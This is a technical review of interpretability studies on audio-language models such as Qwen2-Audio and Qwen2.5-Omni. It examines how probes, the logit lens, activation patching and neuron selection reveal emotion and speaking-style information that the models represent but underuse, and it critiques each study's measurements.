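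CKA also depends mainly on the directions in which the vectors vary most. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a text model, starting with those that varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before the change in CKA exceeded the difference between two models trained from different random starting points. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%.

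CKA also comes out too high when the vectors are long and the examples are few, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. For two sets of unrelated noise, CKA is about *p* / (*n* + *p*), where *n* is the number of examples and *p* is the length of each vector. Koduru and colleagues had about 1,500 pairs of clips for each pair of styles, and Qwen2-Audio's decoder vectors have 4,096 numbers, so CKA for unrelated noise would be about 0.73. The bias is smaller for real activity, which varies in far fewer directions than noise does.

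In Whisper, CKA between styles ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 across the encoder layers, while probe accuracy rose from 50% to 83%. Koduru and colleagues rightly conclude that a high CKA doesn't mean the style information is missing.

### Following speaking style through four models

The four models were Whisper-large-v2, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma-4B, a spoken-dialogue model that can clone voices. The seven styles were default, happy, sad, confused, enunciated, laughing and whispered. The first four columns of numbers give probe accuracy, and the last gives the share of clips whose tone the model itself described correctly.

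| Model | Best encoder layer (%) | Entering decoder (%) | Mid-decoder (%) | Last decoder layer (%) | Model's description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 | 83 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85 | 81 | 78 | 74 | 54 |
| Chroma-4B | 85 | 57 | 80 | 60 | 23 |

Qwen2-Audio kept the most style information to the end of the decoder but gave the worst descriptions. At its projector, CKA fell from about 0.95 to 0.60, but the probe's performance dropped only slightly. Koduru and colleagues infer that the projector rearranges the information without removing it. This is correct but unsurprising, because the projector is a single linear map, and a linear probe can undo such a map unless it merges different inputs.

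The steady 79% in Qwen2-Audio's decoder is also less impressive than it looks. The probes read the vectors at the audio positions, but the model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at the final position of the prompt. Each layer can copy information from the audio positions to the final one, but the vectors at the audio positions after the last layer can't affect the answer because no later layer can copy from them.

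For the same reason, the decline in Qwen2.5-Omni may be harmless. Once the decoder has copied the style to the final position, the audio positions no longer have to carry it. Koduru and colleagues partly attribute the decline to Omni's multi-layer projector, but the probe still scored 81% immediately after the projector and dropped to 74% inside the decoder.

Chroma's results are the hardest to interpret. Its audio encoder feeds a 36-layer language model, followed by a 16-layer "backbone" and a 4-layer decoder, and the table's decoder columns cover only these last two parts. Koduru and colleagues didn't probe the language model. CKA between styles was 0.98 to 1.00 throughout it, which they took to mean that style had collapsed before reaching it. Their Whisper result shows why that inference is unsafe.

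Accuracy then recovered from 57% to 80% within the backbone. The paper suggests that the backbone partly reconstructs the style from context, but the words can't supply it because the speakers read the same sentences in all seven styles. The information must have either reached the backbone by another route or survived in a form that the probes missed at the start of the backbone, perhaps in the order of events, which averaging discards.

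The accuracy of the models' descriptions varied greatly by speaking style. Qwen2.5-Omni was right about 94% of the whispered clips and 85% of the laughing ones, but only 30% of the sad ones and 4% of the confused ones. Qwen2-Audio was right about 54% of the default clips and 4% of the sad ones. Chroma correctly described about half of the laughing clips and under 2% of the sad ones.

### The leakage ratio

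To measure whether these descriptions depend more on the words or the voice, Koduru and colleagues use normalised mutual information (NMI). It is 0 when knowing one thing doesn't help to predict another, and 1 when each determines the other. Their leakage ratio is

leakage = NMI(answer, text) / [NMI(answer, text) + NMI(answer, style)]

Suppose a speaker reads "Happy reading!" and a weather forecast, each in a happy and a sad voice. If a model answers "happy" to both readings of "Happy reading!" and "sad" to both readings of the forecast, its answers depend only on the text. The NMI is then 1 for text and 0 for style, and the ratio is 1. If the model answers "happy" to both happy readings and "sad" to both sad ones, the ratio is 0. If it answers "sad" only when the forecast is read in a sad voice, text and style matter equally, so both NMI values are about 0.34 and the ratio is 0.5.

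| Model | NMI with text | NMI with style | Leakage ratio | Ratio with sentences in seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.234 | 0.006 | 0.977 | 0.787 |
| Chroma-4B | 0.254 | 0.047 | 0.844 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.140 | 0.374 | 0.272 | 0.020 |

The ratio has a serious bias because there are many sentences and only seven styles. Suppose a model guesses at random between two answers on a large set of sentences, each recorded once in a happy voice and once in a sad one. Both recordings of a sentence will get the same answer about half the time, so knowing the sentence appears to remove half the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing the style removes almost none. The leakage ratio is then close to 1, although the model used neither the words nor the voice.

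Mutual information tends to rise with the number of groups, and the usual correction subtracts the value expected from random groupings (*FastAMI*, 2023). Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, add that the normalisation itself introduces a bias that depends on the output under evaluation. The effect is weaker for the Expresso sentences than in the coin example because each sentence has at least seven recordings, but it pushes the ratio in the same direction.

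Koduru and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and recalculate the ratio after sorting the sentences into seven groups by vocabulary. The models stayed in the same order, but Chroma's ratio fell from 0.844 to 0.318, so their description of it as "content driven" depends on how finely they divide the text. The grouped version probably errs in the opposite direction, since a group based on vocabulary can mix cheerful and gloomy sentences.

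The NMI with style is more reliable than the ratio, and it differs greatly between the two Qwen models (0.374 against 0.006). Qwen2-Audio gave the same answer in all seven styles for 31% of the sentences, and Qwen2.5-Omni did so for fewer than 1%. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in every style, including whispered and laughing.

### How much of the gap comes from measurement

The gap between the probes' scores and the models' descriptions may be overstated, because they did different tasks. The probes learned from thousands of labelled clips how Expresso uses labels such as "enunciated" and "confused". The models described the clips in their own words, which software then sorted by keyword.

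The keyword list has no entry for "default" or "enunciated". The models still scored 29% to 67% on these styles, so "neutral" presumably counted as correct for both. If so, a model that always replied "neutral" would score 2/7, or 29%, more than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma did. That would make the stated chance level of 14.3% the wrong baseline for the descriptions.

The prompt also includes the question "What is the person saying?" before the question about tone, and the software labels each reply with the first keyword it matches, checking for "happy" before "whisper". If a model quotes "Happy reading!" and then correctly describes a whisper, its reply could count as "happy", which would lower its accuracy and raise its leakage ratio. All three models gave the same answer in every style for only seven sentences, all containing explicit emotion words. Koduru and colleagues take this as support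 for the ratio, but keyword matching on quoted words could produce the same pattern.

Asking for a transcript may make a model worse at recognizing emotion, as it did for Qwen2-Audio in the *VoxEmo* tests. Qwen2-Audio also does far better when it has to choose from a list. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities it gave to five emotion words, excluding "neutral", and the correct word had the highest probability for 64.4% of clips. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* gives nearly equal MELD scores for Qwen2-Audio (55.3%) and Qwen2.5-Omni (57.0%), although a model can do fairly well on MELD from the words alone.

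Measurement is unlikely to explain everything, because "whispering" was in both the prompt and the keyword list but still almost never appeared in Qwen2-Audio's responses. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's much better results to its training to produce speech. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their projectors, decoders and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

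Koduru and colleagues also tried to close the gap by retraining only Qwen2-Audio's projector, to strengthen style and suppress content. A classifier on the new projector's output identified the style of 93% of validation clips, though these came from the same speakers as the training clips. The accuracy of the model's own descriptions fell slightly, from 19.7% to 18.0%. The researchers conclude that no linear projector can disentangle style from words. But the training didn't test whether the decoder could still use the projector's output, so the descriptions may have failed to improve simply because it couldn't.

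### How the layers divide the work

A probe can detect style in the encoder long before the decoder can produce the label for it. Yang and colleagues studied how the label emerges in the decoder using the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer. They used three older models and 500 clips for each of four properties: the speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the animal making a sound. At each decoder layer, they measured how often the correct label was the most probable of the possible labels.

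They summarised the results as a "critical layer", an average of the layer numbers in which more accurate layers count for more:

*ℓ*\* = Σ *sₗℓ* / Σ *sₗ*

Here *sₗ* is the amount by which the accuracy at layer *ℓ* exceeds 1.2 times chance, or zero if it doesn't. For emotion, the critical layer was between 28.8 and 30.9 in the three models, later than for any other property. For gender, it was between 23.9 and 25.6. These are late layers in decoders of about 32 layers, but the lens detects information only once the output step can turn it into the right word, so the decoder may hold the emotion in another form much earlier.

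Properties with earlier critical layers also tended to have higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that an early decision leaves more layers to refine it. The correlation is across properties and prompts, with at most twelve points per model, and in two of the models it was statistically clear only with gender excluded. The correlation could also arise if hard properties rise above the threshold later.

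For clips the models labelled correctly, lens accuracy generally rose with depth. For clips they labelled incorrectly, it peaked at an earlier layer and then fell sharply. Accuracy at the last layer has to be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, because the clips were split by whether the final answer was correct. But the earlier peak suggests that some models rank the right label first partway through and then switch to a wrong one.

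Yang and colleagues also blocked the final position from drawing directly on the audio, so it could use only the preceding text positions. Accuracy usually dropped a lot. The models therefore seem to collect much of the information they need from the audio positions when they answer, which is why a probe at those positions and a lens at the final position can give such different results for the same layer.

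Inside the encoder, training for emotion recognition mostly changes the later layers. In *Behind the Scenes*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted Whisper to recognise four emotions in IEMOCAP. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to some of them. The early layers' contributions hardly changed, while those near the top changed substantially. When Ma and colleagues applied the final classifier to each layer, its predictions moved sharply towards the final answer only from about layer 27 of 32. This layer-by-layer analysis used just 100 clips.

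Adaptation raised the unweighted average recall of Whisper-large-v2 from 58% to 77% on unseen speakers. The 58% comes from a classifier trained on the frozen encoder, so it is roughly comparable to the 82% that Koduru and colleagues got from the last layer of the same encoder, though they classified seven styles instead of four emotions. Expresso's styles include whispering and laughing, which are acoustically distinctive, so they may be easier to tell apart than IEMOCAP's emotions. Koduru and colleagues give only one probe score for all seven styles, so it is unclear how well their probes recognised happy and sad speech.

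## Telling a failure to hear from a failure to use what was heard

When a probe finds anger in a model's layers but the model answers "neutral", the cue got at least as far as the layer the probe read. Koduru and colleagues found a large gap of this kind for speaking style, but their probes couldn't show what went wrong after that point. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged try to identify which stage of the model is responsible. They name the three possible causes described earlier: perception failure, where the encoder or projector loses the cue; interpretation failure, where the decoder represents the wrong category; and underuse, where the decoder represents the right category but doesn't fully express it in the answer.

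They tested three models with Whisper-style encoders (Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio) and one with a different encoder design, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. The recordings were happy, sad, angry and neutral clips from CREMA-D and VESUS, plus 430 clips from IViE, a collection of British speech. In the IViE clips, 72 speakers read three short sentences, such as "He is on the lilo", once as a statement and once as a question.

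### How the three tests work

Peng and Nuchged looked for perception failures by training linear probes on the encoder layers and the projector's output, then comparing the scores with those from an untrained network. If probes on the trained network score no higher, the network has probably lost the cue or never represented it.

To look for interpretation failures, they used the logit lens, as *AudioLens* did. It multiplies the vector *hₗ* from an earlier layer *l*, at the position where the model is about to write its answer, by the model's output matrix *U*:

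*z* = *U hₗ*

This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, as if the model had to answer straight after layer *l*. To compare anger with neutral, Peng and Nuchged combine the scores for "angry" and "Angry", then subtract the combined score for "neutral" and "Neutral", so a result above zero favours "angry".

Peng and Nuchged summarise each layer by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen angry clip scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Suppose every angry clip scores −1 and every neutral clip scores −3. The AUC is 1, but a model that used these scores and answered "angry" only above zero would answer "neutral" every time. A high AUC shows that the layer separates the emotions, even if the model gives every clip the same answer. For four emotions, they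 compute the AUC for each emotion against the other three and average the results.

To look for underuse, they ask the same question under three conditions. The model gets only the transcript (the baseline), only the recording, or the transcript with a written cue such as "(with anger)" (the reference). They then calculate how much of the distance from baseline to reference the recording covers:

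recovery = (audio − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Each term is recall averaged over the emotions. If the model scores 0.25 with the transcript, 0.45 with the recording and 0.95 with the written cue, the recovery is 0.20 / 0.70, or 29%. This means the recording produced 29% of the improvement over the transcript that the written cue did.

The diagnosis combines all three tests. When the recording scores below the reference, Peng and Nuchged call the shortfall underuse if the best layer's AUC is at least 0.75, and a partial interpretation failure if it is 0.65 or lower. A poor probe result at the projector takes precedence and counts as a perception failure.

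### Eleven combinations of model and recordings

The table leaves out DeSTA2.5 on CREMA-D because of training contamination. "Strong" means an AUC of at least 0.81 at the best layer, and "weak" means 0.63 or lower.

| Recordings | Model | Lens signal | Recovery | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IViE | Qwen2.5-Omni | Strong | 36% | Underuse |
| IViE | Phi-4 | Strong | 31% | Underuse |
| IViE | Audio Flamingo 3 | Strong | 30% | Underuse |
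| IViE | DeSTA2.5 | Strong | 0% | Complete underuse |
| CREMA-D | Qwen2.5-Omni | Strong | 48% | Underuse |
| CREMA-D | Phi-4 | Weak | 23% | Perception failure |
| CREMA-D | Audio Flamingo 3 | Strong | 92% | Close to reference |
| VESUS | Qwen2.5-Omni | Weak | 24% | Partial interpretation failure |
| VESUS | Phi-4 | Weak | 16% | Perception failure |
| VESUS | Audio Flamingo 3 | Strong | 43% | Underuse |
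| VESUS | DeSTA2.5 | Strong | 59% | Underuse |

Seven of the eleven combinations show underuse, but four of those are about questions and statements. Of the seven emotion combinations, three show underuse.

The IViE results are also the least reliable. Peng and Nuchged trained a second linear classifier on the decoder's vectors at the answer position and measured how many bits of information about the label it could extract. The classifier extracted 0.23 to 0.41 bits from three of the models, out of the 1 bit in a question/statement label, and for Audio Flamingo 3 the confidence interval includes zero. One of the three sentences also changes its wording, from "We live in Ealing" to "You live in Ealing?", so the pronoun reveals the answer. The classifier extracted the full bit from DeSTA2.5, yet the model answered "statement" for every clip unless the cue was in writing.

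Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D needs the least explanation of the four exceptions because it did nearly as well from the voice as from the written cue.

Phi-4 accounts for two more diagnoses of perception failure, on CREMA-D and VESUS. On CREMA-D, a probe on the middle of its encoder identified the emotion of 84% of the clips, but a probe on the projector's output identified only 54%, slightly worse than on an untrained network. On VESUS, the encoder didn't represent emotion well at any depth. The diagnosis is convincing for VESUS but doubtful for CREMA-D, where the second classifier still extracted 0.93 of a possible 2 bits from the decoder. The words can't have supplied this information, because the sentences are fixed. Some of it may reflect the classifier's familiarity with particular actors, but a good part of the emotional information must have passed through the projector in a form that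 the probe on time-averaged vectors missed.

The last exception is Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS. A probe on its projector output was right 71% of the time, but the lens signal was weak. Peng and Nuchged call this a partial interpretation failure, but the low AUC doesn't establish that the decoder represented the wrong emotion. The decoder may just hold the emotion in a form that the lens can't read.

### The written cue as a ceiling

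The recovery figures depend heavily on the reference, and a written cue makes the reference task very easy. A model that reads "(with anger)" can repeat the word without hearing anything. People can't match that accuracy from the voice either. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* that listeners' majority choice matched the intended emotion in only 64.6% of synthetic clips modelled on CREMA-D.

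Audio Flamingo 3's recovery is higher when measured against a more realistic ceiling. The model had an average recall of 57% on VESUS, and its recovery of 43% with the written cue as the ceiling implies a baseline of about 25%. A linear probe on its projector output scored 69%. With that score as the ceiling, the recovery would be about 73%. The probe isn't a true ceiling, since a better classifier might extract more, but its score is at least based on the sound.

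The lens results support the same conclusion. If the scores for questions and statements follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 means that even a model that made full use of the signal, with the best possible cutoff, would get only about 75% of answers right.

Recovery can also be inflated by a transcript-only baseline that is too low. In a supplementary test on ESD, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 15.9% with the transcript, 37.1% with the recording and 97.0% with the written cue, for a recovery of 26%. But ESD has every sentence in every emotion, so a model that sees only the transcript should average 25% if it always names one of the four emotions. The score of 15.9% suggests that over a third of its transcript-only answers named none of them. With the baseline at 25%, Qwen2.5-Omni's recovery drops to 17%, and Phi-4's drops from 17% to 2%. Some of the apparent contribution from the voice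 is probably just the model giving a valid answer more often.

Peng and Nuchged call the reference a practical upper bound and acknowledge that any model that gives the voice less weight than text would produce the same pattern. The percentages are useful for comparing models on the same recordings, but "recovers 43%" doesn't mean that the model ignores 57% of what it could have heard.

### Three ways to edit the answer

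A strong lens signal could be a by-product that has no effect on the answer. To test this, Peng and Nuchged altered the decoder's activity at the best layer and measured how the answer changed. They used pairs of emotions, such as neutral and angry.

The simplest edit is direction injection, the method behind the rise from 37% to 100% mentioned earlier. The direction is the difference between the average answer-position vectors for angry and neutral clips:

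*d* = *μ*(angry) − *μ*(neutral)

At the chosen layer, they add *αd* to a new clip's vector *h*, where *α* sets the strength, and let the remaining layers run as usual. For Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, the added vector is about 19% as long as a typical *h* when *α* is 1, which is a substantial change.

They measure the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of "angry" over "neutral". In that example, each unit of *α* added 2.01 to the log-odds on average, which multiplies the odds by about 7.5. The effect was in the predicted direction in all 18 combinations of model, recordings and contrast.

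Activation patching uses a vector from a single clip instead of an average. Peng and Nuchged take two clips of the same speaker saying the same sentence, one angry and one neutral. They save the answer-position vector from the angry clip and insert it at the same layer while the model processes the neutral clip, then do the reverse. In Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, the angry vector raised the log-odds of "angry" by 3.37 and the neutral vector lowered them by 3.38. The shifts were about 8 in each direction for Audio Flamingo 3 and about 0.5 for Phi-4. The same swap at the first layer had almost no effect.

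This is good evidence that information about the emotion has reached the answer position by that layer, but weaker evidence that the model had been suppressing it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the swap took place at layer 26 of 28, so the inserted vector passed through only two more layers before the output. By then the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so replacing the vector with one computed for a different answer will tend to change the output, with or without suppression.

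The third edit targets a small number of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it rewrites a vector of 3,584 numbers using at most 64 of 28,672 features, then converts the result back. Peng and Nuchged estimate each feature's influence by multiplying its activity by the rate at which the log-odds change with that activity. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 95% of the total influence, between 33 and 102 features, and push only those towards their average values for angry clips.

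The table shows how the edit affects angry clips in the neutral/angry contrast. The recall columns give the share of angry clips labelled angry before the edit and after it at the best strength tested.

| Model | Recordings | Log-odds per unit of *α* | Direction injection (%) | Sparse features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | CREMA-D | 2.01 | 37 → 100 | 17 → 100 |
| Phi-4 | CREMA-D | 0.48 | 45 → 100 | 33 → 100 |
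| Audio Flamingo 3 | CREMA-D | 2.57 | 96 → 100 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | VESUS | 1.09 | 17 → 100 | 12 → 100 |
| Phi-4 | VESUS | 0.31 | 12 → 65 | 9 → 78 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | VESUS | 2.80 | 61 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| DeSTA2.5 | VESUS | 2.92 | 60 → 100 | 59 → 100 |

The two starting points differ partly because the autoencoder copies the vector imperfectly. For Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, merely passing the vector through the autoencoder seems to have cut recall of anger from 37% to 17%.

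The edits also had opposite results for DeSTA2.5 on IViE. Direction injection never changed an answer to "question", even at eight times the average difference, while the sparse edit did so for all of the question clips at a strength of 1. Peng and Nuchged attribute the failure of direction injection to the model's strong preference for "statement", but that doesn't explain why the sparse edit overcame the preference so easily.

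Some of the selected features follow the sound, but that doesn't establish that they represent anger. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the activity of the three most influential features for neutral/angry on CREMA-D correlated with loudness at about −0.7, and loudness is a known confound in this contrast. One of the three also ranks in the top three for happy/sad, and even for question/statement. Phi-4 has a feature that ranks in the top three for all five contrasts. A feature that helps the model choose between any two words the prompt offers would also rank highly across contrasts, whether or not it had anything to do with emotion.

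### Why 100% recall is not restored hearing

Direction injection adds the same vector to every clip. Suppose the model answers "angry" when a clip's score is above zero and, as a simplification, that the injection also adds the same amount to every score. Three angry clips start at −3, −1 and 1, and three neutral clips start at −5, −4 and −2.

| Added to every score | Angry clips labelled angry | Neutral clips labelled angry | Overall accuracy |
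|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 83% |
| 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 50% |

Recall of anger is perfect in the last two rows, but in the last row the model labels every clip angry. The order of the clips never changes. The angry clip that began at −3 stays below the neutral clip that began at −2, so the model is no better at telling those two apart.

The rise from 37% to 100% in Qwen2.5-Omni has this problem, since an instruction to answer "angry" every time would also give 100%. Peng and Nuchged describe the effect as a directional bias and note that some clips of the other class also cross the boundary. But their tables give recall only for the target emotion, so readers can't tell whether overall accuracy went up or down at any given strength. They could have settled this by choosing *α* on one set of clips and reporting recall for both emotions on another.

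At a moderate strength, accuracy may well have improved, as in the middle row. That would mean the model was already separating the emotions reasonably well but had its cutoff in the wrong place. Qwen2.5-Omni's large gain on CREMA-D also suggests a misplaced cutoff, because it came from the answer-bias correction described earlier, which doesn't change the model's layers. DeSTA2.5's result on VESUS fits this explanation too. Its lens signal peaked at layer 32 of 32, where the lens reads the same vector as the model's own output step. If the scores there rank the clips well but the answers are still poor, a misplaced cutoff is a likely cause. This can reasonably be called underuse, but it is a much more ordinary fault than hearing an emotion and discarding it.

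### A repair that depends on the recording

Training gives better evidence of a failure to use information, because a trained model can respond differently to each clip. Peng and colleagues repeated their probe measurements after training the small additions to Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni described earlier. Across 11 tasks about sound, including emotion, accuracy rose by about 27 points in both models, but probe accuracy at the last layer rose by only 7 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen2.5-Omni. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using information that the layers already held, although the comparison can't measure exactly how much.

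They also switched the additions on at only the audio positions or only the text positions. On tasks about the recording as a whole, such as identifying the speaker's emotion or accent, the audio positions alone gave 76% of the improvement in Gemma and 68% in Qwen2.5-Omni, while the text positions alone gave 22% and 27%. Training earlier layers also worked better. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training layers 2 to 11 raised accuracy on these tasks by 12.8 points, compared with 7.8 for layers 18 to 27.

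The most effective repair changed how the decoder processes the sound early on, long before the late layers that Peng and Nuchged edited. A late edit can force an answer, but an edit can work even if the fault is elsewhere.

### When a written claim contradicts the voice

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (October 2026) tests for underuse in a harsher setting. Its 3,594 items use recordings from RAVDESS and MUStARD++. In the conflict items, the prompt contains a false claim about the voice, such as "The speaker's emotion is angry" for a happy recording, and a warning that the description may not match. In EMIS and VoxParadox, by contrast, the misleading words are in the speech.

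Six models followed the claim 78% of the time on average. Qwen2-Audio followed it on nearly 99% of the emotion items, although it identified 54% of the emotions from the recording alone. Guessing would give 12.5%. The paper traces the mechanism only in Qwen2-Audio.

First, a probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from encoder layer 13 onwards, including after the projector. This rules out a perception failure for gender. The paper concludes the same for vocal cues in general, but it reports no probe for emotion, which is much harder to identify. The 54% score is better evidence that some emotional information gets through. Attribution patching then used gradients to estimate how much changing the activity in each part of the model would change the answer. Text positions contributed about 18 times as much as audio positions.

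The paper then tried a published repair called back-patching, from *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). The researcher runs the model once, saves the vectors at the audio positions in a late layer, and writes them into an earlier layer in a second run, so the layers after it process the sound a second time. Cho and colleagues used it on conflicts between facts, such as a recording that mentions closed stations and a text that mentions open ones. Averaged over eight languages, it raised the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that matched the recording from 30% to 46%.

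On emotion, back-patching closed at most 12% of the gap between the true label and the claimed one, and no answers changed. The paper also ran a positive control on factual questions, the kind of task where the method is supposed to work, and that failed too. On 300 rebuilt items, accuracy went from 20.7% to 21.3%, with 14 answers fixed and 12 broken. The paper compares this with the published gain of 16 points, but the paper's items were all in English, where Cho and colleagues gained only 10. Even a 10-point gain is outside the paper's confidence interval, whose upper end is 4 points. The speech synthesiser was different, and the method may depend on settings tuned to the original recordings. Because the control failed, the failure on emotion can't show whether conflicts over emotion and conflicts over facts work differently inside the model, and the paper rightly doesn't conclude that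 they do.

Weakening the text's influence worked better than strengthening the sound. Attention knockout stops chosen positions from drawing on the written claim. Blocking only the answer position had no effect on emotion items, because the positions holding the question and answer options had already taken in information from the claim. Blocking every position after the claim raised the share of answers that matched the voice from 0% to 53%. This is almost exactly the model's score when the prompt contains no claim, as expected, since blocking all those positions amounts to deleting the claim. The same block also cut accuracy on items with a true claim from 100% to 37%.

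A narrower edit is more informative. Blocking access to the claim only in layers 10 to 21, while the model wrote a free description, cut the share of descriptions with the false emotion from 100% to 38% and raised the share with the true one from zero to 50%. Accuracy on items with a true claim didn't fall, and the model could still use the claim when there was no recording. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the 38% runs from 21% to 57%. According to the paper's abstract, the effect appears only in free descriptions, but the 53% result comes from the paper's own multiple-choice test. The multiple-choice format lacks a version of the edit that doesn't damage the model.

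### Where the sound enters the decision

These results suggest that text positions gather information and pass it on before the model answers. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (March 2026), Chen, Huang and Lee traced audio information along the same route in five models, including Qwen2-Audio and DeSTA2.5, using questions about emotion, gender, language and animal sounds.

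They run the model on the original recording, then on silence of the same length. During the silent run, they replace the vectors at the text positions in one layer with those from the original run, and see how much of the right answer's probability comes back:

recovery rate = (*P*(patched) − *P*(silent)) / (*P*(original) − *P*(silent))

If the right answer has a probability of 0.80 with the recording, 0.20 with silence and 0.65 after the replacement, the recovery rate is 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. The audio positions still contain silence, so the later layers can't get any more information about the recording from them. A high rate therefore means that most of the information needed for the answer had already reached the text positions by that layer.

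In the two Qwen models, the rate stayed near zero until about layer 18 and rose steeply in the last third of the decoder. In the DeSTA models, it rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Mistral's Voxtral, it peaked much earlier for emotion and gender. When Chen, Huang and Lee replaced the vector at only one position, the effect was largest at the final position of the prompt in every model. The late rise in Qwen2-Audio matches the logit-lens results from *AudioLens*, but the differences between models are a reason not to apply one model's layer numbers to another.

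The study includes only questions that the model answered correctly with the recording and wrongly with silence. It shows how information from the sound reaches the answer when the model succeeds, so it can't show where the process fails when a model gets an emotion wrong.

Models almost never recognised mildly frustrated voices, and the cause may differ between models. Luo and colleagues trained probes to tell these clips from neutral readings by the same synthetic voice, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy was 67% in the middle of the encoder and 61% at the answer position. In MiMo-Audio, an open model from Xiaomi, it fell from 69% to 55% before the sound reached the language model, and was at chance by the answer position. Qwen2.5-Omni's failure looks like underuse of a weak signal, while MiMo-Audio's looks mostly like a failure of perception.

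When the words also expressed frustration, the voice began to affect the label. In Qwen2.5-Omni, its effect was 11 points larger for the clips with the clearest vocal difference than for those with the faintest. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model uses vocal evidence only once the words raise the possibility of frustration. A fixed cutoff on a score that combines words and voice would produce the same result. With neutral words, the score would be too far below the cutoff for a slightly irritated voice to raise it past, while words expressing frustration would bring it close enough for the voice to change the label.

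## Finding emotion-sensitive neurons and testing their effect

Peng and Nuchged edited whole vectors or groups of features late in the decoder. Zhao and colleagues work with smaller, existing parts of the model: the gate values, or neurons, in the decoder's feed-forward blocks. They look for emotion-sensitive neurons, which are active more selectively for one emotion and affect recognition of that emotion when removed or amplified. They published the study in July 2026 at ACL, a large conference on language processing.

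They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast, using five emotions from each dataset. They set aside a balanced test set, played the remaining clips to each model, and recorded the activity of the decoder's neurons whenever the model chose the right emotion. They ranked the neurons separately for each emotion and selected the top 0.5%. Then they ran each model on the test clips with those neurons switched off or amplified. A Qwen2.5 decoder of this size has 28 layers of 18,944 gate values, so 0.5% is about 2,650 neurons per emotion.

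### Counting how often a neuron fires

A neuron fires at a position if its gate value there is above zero. The SiLU function that produces the gate value never changes the sign of its input, so a neuron fires whenever its input is positive. For each emotion *e*, Zhao and colleagues count the positions where the neuron fires, *K*(*e*), and divide by the total number of positions in the clips of that emotion, *T*(*e*):

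*P*(*e*) = *K*(*e*) / *T*(*e*)

If a neuron fires at 4,200 of the 10,000 positions in the angry clips, its firing probability for anger is 0.42. This measures how often the neuron fires but not how strongly, so a gate value of 0.01 counts as much as a value of 5.

The count covers every position except padding and special markers. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, a follow-up by the same group, also excludes the written instruction. This is sensible because the instruction is almost the same for every clip. If it fills a third of the positions and a neuron fires there at the same rate for every emotion, a difference of 0.12 in firing rate between two emotions at the other positions shrinks to 0.08 when the instruction is included.

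### Four rules for selecting neurons

All four rules start from the firing probabilities. The frequency rule uses them directly:

frequency(*e*) = *P*(*e*)

The entropy rule first divides each probability by the neuron's total over all emotions, to get shares *p*(*e*) that add up to 1. It then calculates how evenly the firing is spread, with a low score for a neuron that fires mostly for one emotion:

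entropy = −Σ *p*(*e*) log *p*(*e*)

The mean-deviation rule measures how far the probability for one emotion is from the neuron's average over all emotions, *P̄*, in either direction:

deviation(*e*) = |*P*(*e*) − *P̄*|

The contrast rule takes the emotion for which the neuron fires most and subtracts the probability for the runner-up. The neuron scores zero for every other emotion:

contrast(*e*) = *P*(highest) − *P*(second highest)

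An example with two invented neurons shows how the rules differ. For anger, happiness, sadness and neutral, neuron A fires with probabilities of 0.42, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20, and neuron B with 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93. The table gives their scores for anger.

| Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.42 | 0.95 | B |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 1.352 | 1.386 | A |
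| Mean deviation | 0.12 | 0.01 | A |
| Contrast | 0.12 | 0.01 | A |

Neuron B fires almost all the time, so its firing carries almost no information about the emotion. The frequency rule still ranks it above neuron A, and would for the other three emotions too. Neuron A fires less than half the time but clearly more often for anger, and the contrast rule measures this difference.

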